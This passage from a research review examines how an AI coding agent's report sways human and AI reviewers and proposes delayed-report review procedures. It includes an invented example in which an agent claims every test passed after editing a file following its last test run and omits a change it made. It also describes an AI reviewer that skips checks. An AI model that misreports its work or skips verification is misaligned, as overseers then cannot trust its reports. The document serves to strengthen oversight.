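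Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether an agent's final message misleads AI judges. The judges decided whether an agent's code change had solved a real software problem, and Li checked their decisions against the project's tests. Li randomly showed the judges the change alone, with the agent's message, or with a placebo message. Li expected the agent's message to make judges accept more failed changes, but found no sign of this in any of the three judge models. Judges who saw only the code did accept more failed changes from more capable agents. Hiding the message wouldn't prevent this error, because the code itself was convincing.

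Li's study comes closest to comparing reviewers who read the agent's report first with reviewers who don't see it, but its reviewers were AI models. Li also didn't test showing the report later.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how much an AI reviewer checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page business briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

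In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked every brief and let no errors through when Lijo told it the true rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, which made skipping the check sensible, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The log of lookups also showed that the reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error, and missed errors only when it never looked up the relevant figure. An experiment with people could record which files they open to see whether they checked the relevant figures, although Dissanayake and colleagues found that people sometimes see the evidence and misread it.

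Lijo varied a stated error rate, not an agent's report or when the reviewer read it. A confident report might reduce checking in the same way if a reviewer took it as a sign that errors were rare. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

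## Tests of hiding, delaying or restructuring what reviewers see

Nobody appears to have tested delaying an agent's report until people have reviewed its work, but other fields have tried hiding or delaying information that might sway an expert. Forensic scientists have written the most detailed procedure, designed for comparisons such as deciding whether a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene matches a suspect's clear one. An examiner who has already studied the suspect's print may see features in the smudge that aren't there.

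### Linear sequential unmasking

In 2008, Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking as a remedy for bias in DNA analysis. The examiner analyses the crime scene evidence and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may then change the first analysis as much as they like, provided they document the changes.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too permissive, because a documented change can still result from bias. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also restricts changes. They suggested several ways to do so:

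- Limit how many changes the examiner may make after seeing the suspect's sample.
- Let the examiner add to the first analysis but not delete anything from it.
- Have the examiner rate their confidence in the first analysis. They may then revise tentative judgments, but changing a confident one calls for a check by another examiner who doesn't know the context, or is forbidden.

In code review, the code corresponds to the crime scene evidence and the agent's report to the suspect's sample. If a developer noted that orders for zero items go through, a ban on deletions would preserve that note even if the agent's report later made the behavior look deliberate. But it would also preserve every false alarm. The confidence rule seems more practical. The developer could drop a vague doubt alone, but would need a colleague's agreement to drop a finding they had been sure of.

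Sequential unmasking is for information that the examiner will eventually need. For information they never need, *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018) describes a "case manager", who knows the whole case and passes on only what each examination requires. An agent's report contains both kinds of information. The reviewer eventually needs to know that the agent claims to have run the tests, but never needs its opinion that the solution is clean and robust, so a team could withhold the claim until later and delete the opinion.

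In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version for expert judgments in general, including those with no suspect's sample to compare. The expert still starts with the evidence itself, then sees other information in an order based on how strongly it could bias them, how objective it is, and how relevant it is. *Operation makalu air crash* applies this order to identifying crash victims from their teeth. An examiner should not hear about a gap in a missing person's front teeth before examining the body, and should generally see a photograph before a dental chart, because charts are often less objective.

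By these criteria, a developer would see the shop owner's request first, then the code, then the log of test results, then the agent's description. The criteria can conflict, because the most relevant information is sometimes also the most biasing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers a worksheet to help analysts apply the method in casework.

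Some laboratories have adopted these ideas. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect, partly because of an inquiry into its false match of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Costa Rica's forensic service tried linear sequential unmasking in its questioned documents section, along with training and blind proficiency tests. But *Costa Rica*, a U.S. Department of Justice post about that pilot, reports that very few laboratories have implemented significant measures against bias. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is unclear how crime scene investigators could follow the expanded method at all.

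Adoption doesn't show that the procedure prevents errors. The 2015 article was a proposal without outcome data, and experiments since then have been discouraging.

### Early judgments and late information

In *Bias is persistent* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere had 308 lay participants assess how likely a fictitious offender was to reoffend. Participants applied a standard scoring tool and then gave their own judgment. One group received only the facts the tool required. The other two also received irrelevant details, either before or after using the tool. The details biased people's judgments, and showing them later didn't reduce the bias.

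Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who had both helped develop the expanded method, objected that the method would have excluded irrelevant details altogether. They also criticised the experiment for telling participants the correct score after they had used the tool. This is a serious problem, because sequencing was supposed to protect the scoring. Even participants whose scores were skewed by the details then learned the correct score, which could have hidden much of the benefit of sequencing.

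Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) reply in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists often have no rule for deciding which facts are relevant, so they cannot always exclude the irrelevant ones. They agree that researchers should also test the method's other parts, such as documenting changes. Their result is still a warning for agent review, because irrelevant details that arrived later changed participants' judgments even when they had the correct score in front of them.

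In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) surveyed 252 people from a professional association of US medical examiners about four deaths, each from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. They also received background information and scene photographs, which the researchers had written, selected or edited to suggest either suicide or homicide. Half of the groups saw the autopsy first and the other half saw the background first. Participants decided how each person had died after the first set of material, and again after the second.

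| | Background first | Background last |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their decision after the second set | 16.3% | 45.4% |
| Final decision matched what the background suggested | 141 of 272 (52%) | 193 of 262 (74%) |

The second row adds up the published counts for the four cases. In these totals, the background influenced the final decision more when participants read it last, even though they had already recorded a judgment based on the autopsy alone. This is evidence against Dror and colleagues' claim that background can be so powerful in cases like these that it hardly matters when participants read it.

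The figures should be treated with some caution because each person judged only up to four cases, and more than a third of the possible answers were missing. The study also couldn't measure accuracy, because the researchers had altered the backgrounds and so there were no right answers. A gunshot wound often doesn't show who fired, so it may be reasonable to change one's mind after learning the circumstances.

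Still, these participants changed their minds far more readily than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because they read a story that explained what the photographs left open, while the radiologists saw only a label and a percentage. An agent's report is more like the story, so delaying it may do little to keep it from swaying a reviewer's verdict on debatable points.

### Hiding who wrote the code

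Google has tested hiding the author's name from code reviewers. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues built a browser extension to do this in 2019, which they describe in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. The extension was used by 300 engineers for 5,217 reviews, and another 95 engineers reviewed as usual. Reviewers using it could still read the author's description and could click a button to reveal the name.

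Reviewers correctly guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews. They usually recognised the part of the code or the kind of change, or the author had contacted them. Some found the author's name in a design document linked from the description. But reviewers were unsure who the author was in 95% of coding style reviews, which Google assigns to a random qualified engineer.

A developer who has already approved an agent's plan would probably know some of what its report says even if the report were hidden. Delaying or withholding the report should therefore work better when the reviewer is a colleague who had no part in the task.

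The main drawback the engineers noticed was missing context, which 48% of the 233 who described a drawback mentioned. They wanted to know why the author was making the change, how urgent it was, or how well the author knew the code. Another 21% said it was harder to talk to the author directly. But a third of the 198 who answered a question about benefits said they reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise.

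Just over half of the participants called the reveal button essential, but they used it in only 47 of about 5,160 reviews (0.9%). Some had good reasons to press it, such as checking who would be added to a list of people with control over the code. A team that hides agents' reports could offer a similar button and record each use. Reviewers might press it more often, though, because a report contains more information about the change than a name does.

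When the study began, typical reviewing time rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes among engineers who couldn't see names and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes among those who could. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups after adjusting for the size of the code change and other factors. However, their model doesn't appear to test whether the increase was larger in the group with hidden names, as it was in the raw figures. More than a third of the engineers in that group thought the reviews had been slower.

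The researchers also counted how often engineers later had to undo a change, and hiding names did not make this more common. This is a crude measure of missed errors, though, since engineers can fix an error without undoing the change, or never notice it. The experiment therefore shows that experienced reviewers can work without some familiar information with little visible harm, but not that they find more errors.

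### Deciding before seeing an AI's advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions without thinking. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace so that the meals had fewer carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait for it, or click to request it.

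People followed wrong suggestions less often with these three obstacles than when they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The main result combines all three obstacles, so it can't show how much deciding first contributed.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested timing more directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In two experiments, participants judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it first.

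Deciding before seeing advice seems to make people rely on the advice less even when it is right, as happened with the veterinary radiologists. This should do less harm in agent review. In these experiments, the AI answered the same question as the person, so ignoring good advice meant giving a worse answer. An agent's report mostly describes what the agent did, and the developer still has the code, so a developer who is too sceptical of a true claim will usually just waste a few minutes checking it.

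### A second reviewer who never sees the report

Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner verify the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should stop doing this when the second examiner knows the first one's answer, because such checks tend to reinforce errors while appearing to confirm the result. A 2020 article, as summarised by Forensic Resources, found such bias in reviews of bullet and cartridge comparisons, and also found that higher-status examiners strongly influenced the discussions. Scurich and Albright add that researchers urgently need to find out how well blind verification works, where the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer.

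Two reviewers could check an agent's code change. One would read the agent's report and check its claims, while the other would see only the request and the code. They would compare their lists of errors before discussing them, so that the more senior reviewer couldn't decide early which errors counted. Because one reviewer reads the report, the team could catch false claims about testing, which a single reviewer without the report could not.

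Adding a reviewer who doesn't read the report takes a second person's time, which a team could also spend on having both reviewers read it. In the earlier invented example, a report-first reviewer finds 40% of the visible defects and a reviewer without the report finds 60%. If they work independently, together they find 76% (1 − 0.6 × 0.4), or about 46 of the 60 defects. Two independent report-first reviewers find 64%, or about 38, but they also catch about eight more of the false claims, so the two pairs' totals are almost the same.

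Two people who start from the same report probably won't be independent, for the same reason as two who start from the same AI review. So the mixed pair looks better when defects in the work are the main worry, as they would be for a payment system.

Removing descriptions has also restored detections that AI reviewers had missed, as Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026).

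### Telling reviewers what to look for

A team can also leave the report visible and give the reviewer a specific job. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Less is More* with 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years' experience as professional developers. Participants reviewed code with two security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an encryption method that attackers could break. The researchers told them all to assume that the code compiled and passed all tests.

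One randomly chosen group received no further instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and received a definition of a security vulnerability. Two more groups also received a checklist and had to work through every item. One checklist came from a standard guide, and the other was shorter and tailored to the flaws in that code.

Braz and colleagues report that the security instruction made the probability of detecting a vulnerability eight times as high. That is possible only if fewer than one in eight people detected it without the instruction. If the figure is instead a ratio of odds, which statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes often produce, it could mean a rise from 20% to 67%. Either would be a large improvement from adding a sentence or two of text.

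Neither checklist significantly improved detection further, even though the tailored one listed the kinds of flaw in the code. Many developers seem to know how to find these flaws but don't look for them unless someone asks. In an earlier experiment by Braz and colleagues, a significant number of developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once they knew the code contained one.

The finding may depend on telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for. Dissanayake and colleagues warned all their participants that the automatic checks were basic, and people still missed most of the silent defects. A general warning such as "This report may contain errors" might therefore help much less than "look for changes nobody asked for" or "try the smallest and largest allowed values".

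A developer told to look for security flaws may spend less time checking for wrong prices, and may raise more false alarms. A team would need to base its instructions to reviewers on the errors its agents make, and change them when it changes agents.

### Linking each claim to evidence

A reviewer could see the agent's report as a list of separate claims, each linked to something they can check, instead of one continuous description. "Added a check and all tests pass" would become two entries, one linked to the lines of code and the other to the test log. The reviewer, not the agent, would mark each entry as confirmed.

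A list of claims would be safer if it started with every claim unchecked and used logs that the system recorded automatically. Otherwise, its marks could give false confidence, as the green ones may have done in the agent interface that listed requirements and assumptions.

Even a perfect list of the agent's claims leaves out whatever the agent didn't mention. The review tool could also list the changed files that no claim refers to. In the shop example, this would expose the longer wait for payments. Such a list is easy to produce, but matching a claim to a file doesn't prove the claim is true. Nobody has measured whether the list helps reviewers find more errors.

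### One delayed-report review, step by step

Several of these ideas can be combined into one procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. As an invented example, suppose a developer who didn't work with the agent reviews its change to the shop's checkout.

1. **Task specification.** The review tool shows the owner's request but hides the agent's plan, title, description and commit messages. Before opening the code, the developer writes down what a correct change must do: reject zero and negative quantities, accept an order for one item, and leave the rest of the shop alone.
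2. **Artifact.** The developer reads the forty lines in all three files and tries an order for zero items. The agent's comments inside the code remain visible, since they are part of the work, so some of its claims still get through.
3. **Recorded findings.** The developer lists each problem, says how sure they are of it and makes a provisional decision. The tool then locks the list.
4. **Report.** The tool reveals the agent's description and the command log. The developer checks the claims about testing against the log and looks for anything they had overlooked.
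5. **Reconciliation.** The developer returns to the locked list and decides what to do about each finding. They can close one only by citing evidence other than the agent's word, such as a line of code or an answer from the owner. If they had been sure of it, a colleague must agree. Then they accept the change or send it back.

The finished record might look like this:

| Finding | Before the report | What the agent reported | Outcome |
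|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for zero items go through | Sure | It added a check for negative quantities | Stays open, because the owner asked for positive quantities only |
| The shop waits longer for payments | Sure | Nothing | Stays open until the owner says whether this is acceptable |
| The same check appears twice | Unsure | The second check covers orders from the phone app | Closed after the developer confirms this in the code |
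| Staff can no longer enter returns | Not noticed | Returns now pass through the new check | Added |
| The agent edited a file after its last test run | Not noticed | Every test passed | Added after the developer reads the log |

The report is useful in three of the five rows. It helps the developer dismiss a false alarm and leads them to two problems they wouldn't otherwise have found. The locked list keeps the developer from forgetting the first two findings or explaining them away. Over many reviews, these records would also show how often each agent's reports are wrong and what they tend to leave out.

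### Time, lost context and the last word

Reviews at Google took around four and a half minutes during the experiment, so three minutes of writing would make a typical review about two-thirds longer. That is hard to justify for routine changes unless reviewers find proportionally more errors. The same three minutes would make a half-hour review of payment code only a tenth longer. Teams could reserve the procedure for work where a missed error would do serious harm, and use a short directed instruction elsewhere.

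The form also has to be short. When Jetzen and colleagues gave reviewers a form with several empty spaces for solutions, the reviewers offered only one, and some felt overwhelmed. A list of findings with one confidence rating each is probably about as much as a busy developer will fill in honestly.

The objection that reviewers lose context is stronger when the agent has made a large change and only its report explains how the parts fit together. The request can explain why the owner wants the change, but not why the agent chose a particular design. A reviewer facing four thousand lines could start with a neutral list of the changed files and their sizes, then record a first impression of each part before asking for the agent's explanation of it. If reviewers constantly need to reveal the report, the request may be too vague or the change too large for this kind of review.

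The influence of a report read last may be the hardest problem to solve, judging by the medical examiners and the auditors studied by Fitzgerald and colleagues. The procedure therefore ends with the developer rereading their own findings instead of the agent's report. But the auditors who best resisted management's case made a complete estimate after hearing it, and rereading a list may be too little work to have the same effect.

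A team can check whether this is enough by having a colleague re-examine a sample of closed findings without seeing the agent's report. If many of those findings turn out to be real errors, reviewers are dropping correct findings after reading the report, and someone else should decide which findings to close.
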